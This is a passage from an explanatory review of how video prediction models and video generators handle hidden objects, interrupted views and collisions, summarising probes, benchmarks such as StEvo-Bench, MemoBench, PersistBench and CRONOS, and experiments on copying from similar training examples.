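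A new probe fitted to the predictor's output could nevertheless tell scenes with a ball in the box from the controls almost every time. So the past does affect the output, but not in the form that the encoder uses for a visible ball. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve this by adding a small trainable memory to a frozen V-JEPA 2 predictor and letting later steps look up earlier features. Accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose from 52.6% to 54.4%, or nine more correct pairs out of 506. Simpler memories without this lookup gained one or two pairs. These results fit the idea that stored information also has to reach the prediction, but gains this small could be chance.

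Xie and Alanwar pasted a synthetic coin onto footage of real palms that then closed. The linear probe detected the coin with 75 to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59% once it had closed. In this case the encoder itself had kept little information about the coin.

### VideoMAE and Cosmos

VideoMAE keeps even less. Over all ball sizes, the large version's P(present) was 0.35 at the first step, 0.27 at the second and 0.03 at the third.

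Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts tokens in order and never sees the future, so the test needs a different form. Xie and Alanwar gave it a video up to the moment when a box opens, then compared the log probability of tokens that show the ball with that of tokens that show an empty box. Ball tokens are harder to predict in general, so they subtracted the same difference for a control:

$$M=\big[\log P(\text{ball})-\log P(\text{empty})\big]_{\text{ball in box}}-\big[\log P(\text{ball})-\log P(\text{empty})\big]_{\text{control}}$$

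Whether the result looks like memory depends on the control. Compared with a box that never held a ball, a box that moved for 1.07 seconds with the ball inside gave $M=+20.1$ nats, which looks like memory. In a stricter control, the same ball is visible beforehand but leaves the frame as the box closes. Compared with this control, the moving box gave −2.7 nats after 1.07 seconds and −10.3 after 2.13. Cosmos treated a ball as likely somewhere in the scene because one had recently been visible, but not in the box. Xie and Alanwar can't explain why the value at 2.13 seconds is clearly negative.

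For a stationary box, $M$ was +20.7 and +18.7 nats against the strict control, and positive in 97% and 87% of the 30 scenes. So Cosmos retains information about what is in a stationary box and V-JEPA 2 doesn't, while neither tracks a ball that a box carries away. The Cosmos test used frames smaller than the model's training resolution and a reimplementation of its code, so the contrast between stationary and moving boxes is more reliable than any comparison of the two models.

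### What extra training changed

Xie and Alanwar then trained V-JEPA 2 further with different masks and videos. Besides tube masks, they used partly timed masks, which hide a block from a random moment to the end of the clip, much as an object stays hidden after it goes behind something. The table gives the last step at which P(present) was at least 0.5 for a moving ball while the control was below 0.5.

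| Extra training | Moving ball kept for | Stationary ball | Ball in a moving box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube masks, synthetic scenes (ViT-H) | 1.6 s | Kept throughout | Lost |
| Tube masks, natural video (ViT-L) | 1.1–1.6 s | Mostly lost | – |
| Mostly partly timed masks, natural video (ViT-H) | 1.1 s | Kept throughout | Lost |
| Mixed masks, natural video and 10% container scenes (ViT-L) | 0.5 s | Kept throughout | Kept |

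A model trained to predict features can therefore remember a hidden ball for over a second. But the released models had already trained on tube masks, so some other part of the new recipe must matter, perhaps the clip length or the masking ratio. Xie and Alanwar did not determine which part it was.

The models also seem to have learned something more like separate habits than one concept of a lasting object. After training with tube masks on natural video, ViT-L kept a moving ball but mostly lost a stationary one, which should be easier. With partly timed masks, the ViT-H predictor learned instead that hidden things stay where they were, which is wrong for a moving ball. When Xie and Alanwar added a third world, in which the ball stops where it was last visible, the predictor chose that world in 77% of scenes after 0.8 seconds.

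The model needed separate training on containers. It trained for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes in which balls entered boxes, missed them or left the frame. In 70% of the batches, the mask covered the inside of the box after it opened. Hidden objects count for little in ordinary video because they are rare and take up little of the picture, and this training raised both their frequency and their share of the picture. P(present) for a ball in a moving box rose from at most 0.05 to 1.00, even after 2.93 seconds, while both controls stayed at 0.00. The test scenes came from the same renderer as the training scenes, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would do on other videos. The one exception was a test with a natural-video background, where the score was 0.85 to 0.97. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* applies the same strategy to a video generator, using synthetic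 scenes in which closed containers move and swap places.

### An installed prior and tracking

A model can pass the box test by always predicting that a ball that goes in will be there when the box opens. A model that tracks the ball would also change its prediction when later evidence shows that the ball has gone. Xie and Alanwar tested this with the open strip by leaving the last four frames visible, with no ball in them. The predictor trained mostly on partly timed masks revised its prediction, and its P(present) fell to 0.05 by 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.63 when the end was hidden. For the predictor trained on containers, P(present) stayed between 0.65 and 1.00 until 1.6 seconds.

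An empty strip at the end doesn't show when the ball left, so some confidence early in the gap is reasonable. The experiment with coins and hands gives a clearer case. Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor on clips in which a hand closed over a coin and clips in which there had never been a coin. It predicted a coin in 75% of the first kind and in none of the second. They then showed the coin and took it away 0.8 seconds before the hand closed. The predictor still predicted a coin in every one of these clips. It had learned to predict a coin whenever the hand had held one, a shortcut that fits both kinds of training clip.

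Adding clips with removed coins and container scenes, and training the encoder as well, fixed this on new clips from the same source. The model predicted a coin in every clip where one was in the hand and in none of the others. It did nearly as well on people who weren't in the training clips. But the first test set had only eight events, three of them with a removed coin, and the second had only four, two of them with a removed coin. On 39 events from magic tricks, the model predicted a coin in 56% of clips where one was in the hand and in about 40% of those where someone had removed it.

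### Why IntPhys accuracy rose anyway

Training on containers also raised ViT-H's accuracy on the original IntPhys benchmark from 84.2% to 93.3%. To check whether this gain reflected the new memory, Xie and Alanwar trained on three sets of scenes without container masks. Objects moved normally in the first set, stood still in the second, and jumped to a random position in every frame in the third. They scored IntPhys in two ways, with a fixed context of two frames and with the lowest surprise over several context lengths.

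| Training scenes for ViT-H | IntPhys, two-frame context | IntPhys, lowest surprise | P(present), moving ball after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 |
| Moving objects | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 |
| Still objects | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 |
| Random positions | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 |

None of these sets taught the model to keep a ball in a closed box, yet with a two-frame context the first two matched or slightly beat the container training on IntPhys. With that context, training on still objects raised IntPhys accuracy about as much as training on moving ones, but left the model poor at following a hidden moving ball. Under the other context rule, still objects did no better than random positions. Much of the improvement probably came from practice with rendered pictures, because IntPhys consists of simple rendered scenes and random positions alone gave almost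 half the gain with two frames. Two frames also last only 0.27 seconds, so a screen may already hide the object in both.

The models that learned to follow coins in hands, however, scored 27.2% and 30.6% on IntPhys with two frames, well below chance. Training on containers also did not improve accuracy on the harder scenes of IntPhys 2. This mismatch between following coins and IntPhys accuracy is somewhat uncertain, because Xie and Alanwar's version of the lowest-surprise rule gives the released ViT-H a score of 70.0%, while earlier work reports 87 to 98% for V-JEPA models.

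The random-position scenes raise a problem for the belief probe too. A model can't learn that objects persist from scenes in which they jump in every frame. Yet after training on those scenes, ViT-H kept a hidden stationary ball in at least 88% of scenes, and a moving one in 95% after half a second. A model may be able to pass much of the test by being familiar with the renderer and copying what was last visible. Xie and Alanwar conclude that other renderers and real video are needed to separate these effects from learned permanence.

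## What generated video does when the view is interrupted

Copying what was last visible is also the simplest way for a video generator to seem to remember. The belief probe requires access to a model's internal predictions, which companies don't release for commercial generators. But anyone can test these generators by asking for a video in which something goes out of sight and comes back.

### Copying from the context window

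A generator's context window is the set of earlier frames it can use to draw a new one. Suppose the camera turns from a glass on a table to a blank wall, then back. If frames showing the glass are still in the window, the model can copy the glass from them. In a transformer, the attention layers can do this by comparing the patch being drawn with earlier patches and averaging the best matches. If the glass hasn't changed, the copy is correct, and the model doesn't need to have represented the glass while the camera faced the wall.

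Suppose a tap is filling the glass by one centimetre per second and the camera turns away for three seconds. Every earlier frame shows the water at least three centimetres too low, so the model has to compute the new level. Later layers could adjust what attention copied, but training on the loss does little to teach them how. If the glass covers 2% of the image and a quarter of it fills while out of view, a model that omits the glass gets 2% of the pixels wrong, while one that copies the old glass gets only 0.5% wrong. If contrast is equal throughout, copying removes three quarters of the error and updating the water level removes only the remaining quarter.

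The glass can come back wrong in three ways:

- It vanishes. A model that continues the texture of the table or the last image flow would produce this once the old frames are out of reach.
- It returns changed, perhaps as a taller glass. This is likely when a model redraws the object from the caption or a faint trace and fills in typical details.
- It returns frozen, with the water at its old level. Context copying predicts this, and so does treating every change in the picture as camera motion.

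Even when a model correctly regenerates an earlier view, it may only be copying that view. *SceneMemBench* (2026) therefore tests whether models can return to a view they have already seen and whether they can show the same content from a new viewpoint.

### Processes that stop when unseen

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduced StEvo-Bench, which interrupts the view of processes that should continue unseen. Each of its 225 tasks supplies a starting image and an action that starts a process, such as a hand tipping the first domino. For ordinary video generators, the prompt then specifies that cardboard or a curtain blocks the view, or that the lights go out. Camera-controlled generators instead receive a camera path that turns away from the scene and comes back.

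Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether the video hid the scene, whether the action started the process, and whether the process continued unseen. It also checks for physically impossible events and for incoherence, such as objects that vanish, jump or return in a different form. A video succeeds only if it passes every check. The table gives percentages, with the camera-controlled models in the last four rows.

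| Model | Hid the scene | Process continued | Coherent | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6 | 17.4 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4 | 13.1 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 | 84.7 | 2.9 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 55.4 | 0.0 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-World | 35.6 | 3.4 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
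| GEN3C | 90.6 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

No model reached 10%. HY-WorldPlay and GEN3C usually produced coherent videos, but they mostly froze the scene instead of continuing the process. Genie 3 more often lost or changed something in the scene.

The models often produce the same processes correctly in full view. Without an interruption, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro continued the process in 84.6% of videos on average and succeeded fully in 46.2%. With an interruption, Ma and colleagues report that these averages fell to 17.4% and 12.4%. Their table implies 15.3% and 8.4%, but the drop is large either way. Errors by the automatic judge are unlikely to explain the drop, since the judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time on whether a process had continued, and the raters agreed with each other 75% of the time.

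When camera-controlled models did continue a process, they tended not to follow the specified camera path. In one video, the camera was supposed to keep turning right, but it tilted up to follow a rocket. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because its elaborate camera paths mostly come from renderings of static scenes. Bahmani and colleagues had suggested a similar cause for the loss of movement in their own camera-controlled models.

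### Objects that come back

*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an object returns in its updated state. In each of its 360 clips, the camera turns away from a changing object and then back. A game engine rendered 196 clips, and the other 164 are real recordings of processes such as pouring powder. Each of ten models received the first frame, a prompt and, if it accepted one, the camera path.

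Their Object Reappearance Score uses a segmentation program that searches for the object by its text description. If the program finds it in $n_d$ of the $n_R$ frames after the return, with confidence $p_i$ in each, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}p_i$$

HY-WorldPlay scored 0.58 and the other nine models scored between 0.16 and 0.38. Because the formula includes the program's confidence, an object that returns perfectly can still score below 1. The score also shows only whether an object has vanished. If a half-burned candle comes back at its old height, or as a different candle, the program still detects a candle.

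To assess the updated state, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer yes-or-no questions about each video. LTX-Video passed the most questions about memory, 57.0%, and HY-WorldPlay passed 55.6%. But LTX-Video barely moved the camera, so the object often never left the picture and the model's memory was mostly untested.

An ordinary recording doesn't show what an object did after it left the frame. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) solves this problem with 360-degree video, which records every direction at once. Its benchmark, PersistBench, contains 2,000 pairs of ordinary videos cropped from such recordings. In the input video, an object is in view for a median of 2.6 seconds and then leaves. In the reference video, the camera follows the object throughout. A model receives the input video and the reference camera's path, and has to produce the reference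 video.

Permanence is the share of frames in which both a tracking program and a vision-language model find the object. Appearance compares the object's features with those of the real object. Continuity measures how close the object is to the right place. Each frame scores $e^{-d/\sqrt{A}}$, where $d$ is the distance between the centres of the generated and real objects and $A$ is the real object's average area. The table gives percentages for five of the twelve models, for moving objects in view and then out of view of the input camera.

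| Model | Permanence | Continuity | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN3C | 96.1 → 87.1 | 88.5 → 64.6 | 90.9 → 72.3 |
| TrajectoryCrafter | 99.7 → 77.8 | 97.0 → 56.5 | 94.2 → 66.7 |
| Argus | 99.0 → 62.4 | 95.2 → 59.9 | 85.2 → 49.3 |
| CogNVS | 99.8 → 62.0 | 96.2 → 61.5 | 92.8 → 57.1 |
| 4DGT | 96.2 → 3.9 | 91.3 → 61.1 | 80.0 → 24.0 |

4DGT, which reconstructs a moving 3D scene from video, almost always lost the object. GEN3C usually kept it but was less accurate about where it had gone. GEN3C's continuity score is equivalent to a constant position error of 44% of the object's width (taking the width as $\sqrt{A}$), compared with 12% while the object was in view. Continuity counts only frames in which the tracker found something, so a model can score fairly well even if it lost the object in most frames. The requested camera path may also make the task easier, because it follows the object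 and so gives some information about where the object went.

He and colleagues attribute the drop to training videos in which the main objects stay visible. This explanation agrees with the loss-share account, but they did not test it by retraining a model on different videos.

### Designs with explicit memory

GEN3C and TrajectoryCrafter did well on PersistBench partly because they project what the input video showed into the new view and then generate whatever is missing. He et al. found that models of this kind generally did better on objects out of view. Yet on StEvo-Bench, GEN3C never continued a hidden process. Its stored geometry helps an object reappear, but it doesn't include the later state of a candle that kept burning while hidden.

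VMem, which retrieves earlier views from a memory module, has the same limitation. Ma and colleagues found that it reproduced the first frame almost exactly but didn't advance the process. They judged it only by eye because its images broke up while the camera was turning.

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on 200 cases in which nothing should change and 60 in which an event should happen out of view. HY-WorldPlay led on all seven measures of static memory but started only 19 of the 60 events (31.7%). Static memory also got worse when the camera left and returned repeatedly, so one successful return doesn't show that a model will keep an object the next time the camera leaves.

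Some newer designs generate the unseen surroundings too. *OmniPersist* (2026) couples the visible video to a 360-degree stream that runs at a lower frame rate, so a person who walks out of view can keep walking in the panorama. The paper reports better persistence of moving objects, but the method needs panoramic video for training. Generating a panorama isn't enough by itself, since Argus also does so and kept only 62.4% of moving objects on PersistBench, compared with 84.1% of still ones. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) lists another design, LiveWorld, which has a memory for events out of sight.

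### Other explanations for the failures

A short context window can explain why objects vanish. AETHER, which works with 41 frames, lost objects that were visible before the camera turned. But a short window can't explain why objects freeze, because a model that redraws an object exactly as it was must still have some record of it. *World Observer* (2026) rules out a short window in its tests by having a model generate all 77 frames in a single piece, so no earlier frame is out of reach. More context isn't always better. When Zhou and colleagues changed which past frames a model could use, recent frames plus those relevant to the current view gave better results on most memory measures than the full history.

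Lossy compression is harder to rule out because none of these studies varied the compressor, but two comparisons make it an unlikely main cause. Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro usually continued the same processes when those processes stayed in view, so the models' video codes can represent them. He and colleagues excluded any object that shrank below 2% of the image, and the five models in the table kept at least 96% of moving objects while the objects were in view. A code could still lose small details, such as a slight change in water level.

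Ignored instructions explain part of the StEvo-Bench results. Ma and colleagues write that they exclude videos in which the model failed to hide the scene or start the process, but the percentages for the ordinary generators seem to include most of these videos. CogVideoX hid the scene in at most 50 videos, so if the rest were excluded, a single success would give it a score of at least 2%. The table reports 0.5%. Ignored instructions could therefore account for much of CogVideoX's low score.

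Failing to hide the scene or start the process as instructed can't account for Veo 3's low score. Veo 3 hid the scene in 81.6% of its videos and started the process in 88.0%, so it did both in at least 69.6%. Even if only those videos counted, its success rate would be at most 12.5%. GEN3C followed both instructions in at least 48% of its videos, but the process continued in none.

### Training on hidden and solid objects

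*Training Object Permanence in World Models* tests whether training can give these generators the object permanence they lack. The researchers wrote 150 programs that render short animations with varied objects, lighting and layouts. Half of each clip sets up the scene, and the other half shows the event and its result. They fine-tuned Cosmos3-Nano, an open model with 16 billion parameters, on 1.5 million clips and called the result PWM-WROP.

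Twenty people then compared pairs of continuations from 14 models without knowing which model had made them. They judged agreement with the prompt, natural motion and permanence together. The resulting ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of comparisons.

Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first at 1724, followed by PWM-WROP at 1680 and Seedance 2.5 at 1650. The uncertainty ranges of these four overlap, and the next model scored 1518. Of the four, only PWM-WROP continues the given clip directly, while the others use the clip as a reference and generate the whole scene again. Grok Imagine, the next-best model that continues the clip directly, scored 1457, so raters would be expected to prefer PWM-WROP to it about 78% of the time.

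The 14 models don't include the original Cosmos3-Nano, so we can't tell how much of this came from fine-tuning. The 300 test clips came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so a high rating shows that PWM-WROP can handle new versions of familiar scenes but doesn't show that it has learned permanence in general.

Some of the other models' errors match the shortcuts closely. In one scene, a turntable carries a cup with a ball under it from the front to the back. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly, then lifted the cup that was now at the front and showed the ball under it. The ball had stayed at its old position in the picture, which is what context copying would produce. In another scene, a ball rolls towards a barrier with a hole half the ball's width. Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0 Prime all showed the ball passing through, while PWM-WROP showed it stopping at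 the barrier.

PWM-WROP's ranking varied between the six kinds of test:

| Test | Rank among 14 models |
|---|---|
| A moving object passes behind a screen | 3 |
| A moving screen covers still objects | 1 |
| A container hides an object and may move | 3 |
| An object meets a barrier or an opening | 5 |
| An object loses its support | 2 |
| Objects collide | 8 |

Each of a model's ranks is based on only about nine comparisons, so small differences mean little. Still, PWM-WROP did better on average with hidden objects than with solid ones, and it did worst when objects collided.

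## How contact and causes are imitated from similar examples

A collision is hard to predict by extrapolation because both objects change course when they meet. A model can still generate a convincing collision without representing contact. Its training clips often show one ball approaching another and both changing direction, and it can reproduce the motion that followed similar frames. Researchers call this case-based generalisation, or retrieval. The network's weights may make it behave as if it looked up the most similar clip, although it keeps no library of clips.

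### Copying the nearest collision

When two balls of equal mass collide head-on without losing energy, they swap velocities. If ball A arrives at speed $v$ and ball B is at rest, A stops and B leaves at speed $v$. Suppose the training clips cover values of $v$ from 2.5 to 4.0.

In one test clip, A arrives at a speed of 3.02. The most similar training clip has a speed of 3.00, and copying its ending makes B leave at 3.00. The error of 0.02 is too small for a viewer to notice. In another test clip, A arrives at 1.0. The nearest training clip has a speed of 2.5, so copying its ending makes B leave at 2.5, with 6.25 times the energy A arrived with.

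Two different rules fit every training clip perfectly:

$$v_B=v\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_B=\max(v,\,2.5)$$

The rules also fit every held-out clip from the same range of speeds. The network's prediction at a speed of 1.0 depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn.

Blending several examples instead of copying one doesn't solve the problem. If the prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes $y_i$,

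$$\hat{y}=\sum_i w_iy_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

it can never be smaller than the smallest $y_i$ or larger than the largest. A model that works this way should do well among its training examples and badly beyond them.

### Speeds outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, built a two-dimensional simulator to test this. Each video shows a ball moving at constant speed, two balls of different sizes colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling along a curve. The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips of each type. The models received three frames, enough to work out each ball's velocity, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the simulator's.

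With constant motion at familiar speeds and sizes, the smallest model (22.5 million parameters) had an average velocity error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 clips. The 310-million-parameter model reached 0.012 with 3 million clips. The measuring program alone accounts for 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. On speeds and sizes outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside this range, which for the middle-sized model was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the dataset grew.

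Collisions give a slightly different picture. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists the errors of these models inside and outside the training range:

| Parameters | 30,000 clips | 300,000 clips | 3 million clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 million | 0.027 → 0.187 | 0.024 → 0.200 | 0.023 → 0.153 |
| 89.5 million | 0.030 → 0.241 | 0.019 → 0.166 | – |
| 310 million | 0.024 → 0.270 | 0.016 → 0.173 | – |

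Errors are about 7 to 11 times as high outside the training range as inside it, but more data lowered the errors outside it in three of the four comparisons. So the claim that scale has no effect there is too strong for collisions. These numbers need some caution, because one constant-motion value in the same list does not match the text of Kang and colleagues' paper.

Kang and colleagues then removed speeds from the middle of the range, training one model only on balls moving at 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a speed in between, the generated ball tended to drift towards one of the two trained ranges. A weighted average of the training speeds could have produced the missing ones, so the model was closer to copying examples than to blending them. When the gap was narrower, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In the collision videos, errors were small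 for missing combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples, but large for combinations outside them.

Another experiment trained models only on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them on slower ones. A model that had seen only rightward motion made the slow balls move too fast. When training also included mirrored clips, some slow balls started moving right and then suddenly reversed. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had matched them to leftward clips. Velocity alone would not explain this match, because a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to any leftward ball in training. The model may have relied on how the frames look, since a slow ball barely moves in three frames and its direction is hard to see.

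### Which examples count as similar

To find out whether the models match examples by colour or shape, Kang and colleagues trained one on a dataset in which every ball was red and every square was blue. They then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square immediately after the given frames, as expected if the model matched by colour rather than shape. Red squares likewise turned into balls, and these changes occurred in all 1,400 tests.

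They repeated this for each pair of features. Colour beat size in all 202 tests of that pair, and size beat velocity. Every other feature beat shape. The resulting order is

$$\text{colour}>\text{size}>\text{velocity}>\text{shape}$$

A model with a concept of objects should preserve an object's identity when its features appear in a new combination. These models instead changed the object to fit a familiar combination, even though it was fully visible.

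The order partly follows how many pixels each feature affects. Changing red to blue alters every pixel of the object. Doubling a ball's radius, as in the size tests, quadruples its area. A ball and a square of the same width differ only in the corners, which make up 21% of the square. Velocity fits this explanation less well, because a wrong speed soon puts the whole object in the wrong place. Kang and colleagues didn't test the explanation. They also used extreme values of size and speed, so smaller differences might produce a different order. They found that models could sometimes combine colour with size, or size with velocity, in new ways.

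### What more varied combinations fixed

The same study also found more encouraging results for video prediction. Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other object types, which gives 70 combinations. They held out ten combinations and trained a 456-million-parameter model on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each. People then marked the generated videos that looked physically wrong.

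| Combinations in training | Wrong on familiar combinations | Wrong on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the smallest set included every pair of the eight kinds of object, so a model that had learned what happens when a ball touches a bar should be able to apply this when a jar is also present. The 67% failure rate suggests that the model instead learned what happens in particular arrangements. With 60 combinations, either most new scenes were close enough to familiar ones or the variety led the model to learn more general rules, and the results fit both explanations. The number of videos also rose from 600,000 to 6 million, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Model size also mattered. A model with 89.5 million parameters got 24% wrong after training on all 60 combinations.

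These models did more than replay whole clips, though. If they retrieve, they retrieve pieces of events and can join them in new ways. One model was trained on videos that showed either a moving square with a stationary ball or a ball bouncing off a wall beside a stationary square. It correctly generated both objects moving at once. Another model had seen balls collide and, separately, a ball bounce off a wall. It correctly continued a collision near a wall with a bounce off the wall.

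### Later tests of the copying account

Kang and colleagues trained small models from scratch so that unknown pretraining data couldn't affect the results. This makes the experiment clear, but limits what it can show about commercial generators. Those have billions of parameters and were trained on videos of balls of many colours moving at many speeds, probably including speeds missing from a toy dataset. They may also have learned from text, and their training may favour different rules.

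Newer controlled experiments support some of the original findings and complicate others. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested whether diffusion models could draw objects at sizes and positions absent from training. For positions between the training examples, 97.4% of the results were within two pixels of the correct position. Accuracy fell to 49% at 4.6 pixels beyond the training range and 11% at 5.8 pixels. But when the researchers varied size, the model came closer than copying the nearest training example would have at almost every size outside the range, even when it got the size wrong.

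In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for failed collisions. They trained some models on videos of five equal-sized balls bouncing in a box, and others on videos of a single ball. In the longer five-ball videos, more collisions depended on earlier ones. To avoid counting errors accumulated in earlier frames, they took the balls' positions and velocities from a generated frame, ran the real simulator from there for five frames, and compared the result with the model's output.

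When the model generated all frames together, its error grew with video length for five balls but not for one. Balls passed through each other, split, merged or swapped colours. Generating a few frames at a time, in order, reduced the errors, and so did adding layers to the network. Using more than about 50 denoising steps did not consistently help.

The proposed explanation is that the model can't do enough calculations in sequence. An ideal denoiser outputs the average of the possible futures, and in this simulator the opening frames allow only one. The denoiser must therefore work out the whole chain of collisions even at the first step, when the picture is almost all noise. Later steps don't let the network calculate anything it couldn't calculate at the first, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence. The proof assumes an ideal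 denoiser, and no trained model is ideal.

Retrieval could also explain part of this pattern. The number of possible collision chains grows quickly with length, so the nearest training example to a long chain is less similar to it, while a few frames at a time are easier to match. But it's less clear why copying would depend so much on the number of layers. Both the similarity of the training examples and the number of layers may limit a model, and neither limit requires the model to represent contact.

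The strongest contrary evidence comes from puzzles. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models on Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes up to three boxes, and on FlowFree boards of up to eight by eight squares. It then tested them on Sokoban with four or five boxes and on nine-by-nine FlowFree boards. Models that generated all frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generated one frame at a time solved 32 to 51%, and further training raised their results to 38 to 74%. The paper concludes that the models learned transferable rules. They couldn't have achieved these results by copying whole solutions, but discrete moves let them reuse the same small pictures exactly, which isn't possible for a ball moving at a new speed.

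Physical events that involve more than one law are still harder for models. On *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of falling, colliding and coasting objects, current models generally scored lower when one event had to start from the result of the previous one, such as when a ball must keep the speed it gained in a fall.

### The same event in a different picture

If a model matches by appearance, its predictions should get worse when the picture changes but the physics doesn't. Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) tested this on large open video generators in *CRONOS*. They used a photorealistic game engine to render objects falling off an edge, colliding, or rolling behind something and reappearing. They then changed the viewpoint, surroundings, object colour or object type, one at a time. Because a single frame doesn't determine what happens next, they compared each generated video with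 several physically possible ones and used the best match.

A video counted as a success only if it passed tests of motion, physical plausibility, background, appearance and shape, and no object vanished. The table gives results for six models, which received either one or five frames.

| Model | Frames given | Physical plausibility | Appearance stability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 36% |
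| Cosmos3-Super | 5 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 30% |
| Cosmos2.5-2B | 5 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 23% |
| Wan2.2-14B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 20% |
| Cosmos2.5-14B | 5 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 14% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 6% |

The best models' low success rates come mainly from problems other than physics. Cosmos3-Super rarely failed on plausibility, as judged by a vision-language model, but 45 to 55% of its falls and collisions failed because the object's appearance changed. By contrast, Wan2.2's falls scored highest of all on background and motion but only 0.47 on physical plausibility.

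Begiristain and colleagues measured the effect of each change by dividing the average difference in quality between versions of a scene by the average difference between random seeds. A ratio above 1 means the change mattered more than chance variation in the generator. Changing the viewpoint caused large variation in every model, even though the event stayed the same. They conclude that the models encode predictions in a way that depends on the view. Some viewpoints may also just make an event harder to draw.

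Changing colour had the least effect overall, which is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' ranking. The difference is probably because colour perfectly predicted shape in their conflict experiments, while ordinary video contains balls of many colours. The preference for colour may therefore come from those datasets and not apply to video models in general. Even so, recolouring the object affected MAGI-1 and CogVideoX 1.5 at least as much as changing the random seed.

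*CRONOS* does match Kang and colleagues' finding on model size. The 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 did worse than the 2-billion-parameter version on nearly every measure. But this is one comparison within one family, and the newer Cosmos3-Super beat both after changes to its architecture and data.

The benchmark measures consistency by comparing the quality of predictions, so a model that drew every fall equally badly would count as consistent. None of the changes removes a cause to test whether its effect disappears.

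### Seeing a cause and drawing its effect

*The Flip Test* (2026) comes closer to this by gradually changing a starting picture until the correct outcome flips. All the video models it tested gave nearly the same mix of outcomes throughout. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were given the same pictures and answered in words, changed their answers, but too gradually and too early. The pictures therefore contained usable information that the video models did not use. When the prompt stated the outcome, the video models improved but still made errors, so they had some trouble drawing the result as well as predicting it.

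In *Thinking in Video*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether generators could answer questions about the causes in a video scenario and whether they could render the consequences as a consistent video. Open models produced plausible motion despite scoring near zero on the questions. Closed commercial systems did better on both, but their answers only partly agreed with their videos. Models that also produce sound stated the correct causal logic more reliably than they showed it in their videos.

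A generator that relied on retrieval would draw a plausible effect without identifying its cause. But failing the questions is weak evidence of retrieval by itself, because a generator may have had little training in answering questions. Cases where a model states the right outcome but draws the wrong one are more informative, because they show that causal information in one part of a system does not always control the picture.

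Written prompts can hide this problem. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generator may make an apple fall because it was prompted to. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* covers *WorldReasonBench*, a set of about 400 scenes that models must continue. It reports that detailed step-by-step prompts helped open models most. Commercial models scored about twice as high as open ones, but the best overall score was only 39.8, and Veo 3.1 still made a double row of dominoes fall implausibly.

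### What passive video can reveal about causes

Suppose ball A rolls up to ball B, and B starts to move. Three different facts could be involved:

- B's movement regularly follows A's arrival (correlation in time).
- Their surfaces touch at that moment (contact).
- B would have stayed still if A had not arrived (counterfactual dependence).

Video prediction models can learn the correlation directly because doing so lowers the loss. Contact is usually visible, but a single camera may not show whether object A hit object B or passed just in front of it. Kang and colleagues found cases in which whether a ball fitted through a gap depended on a difference of about a pixel, and their models produced believable but wrong results.

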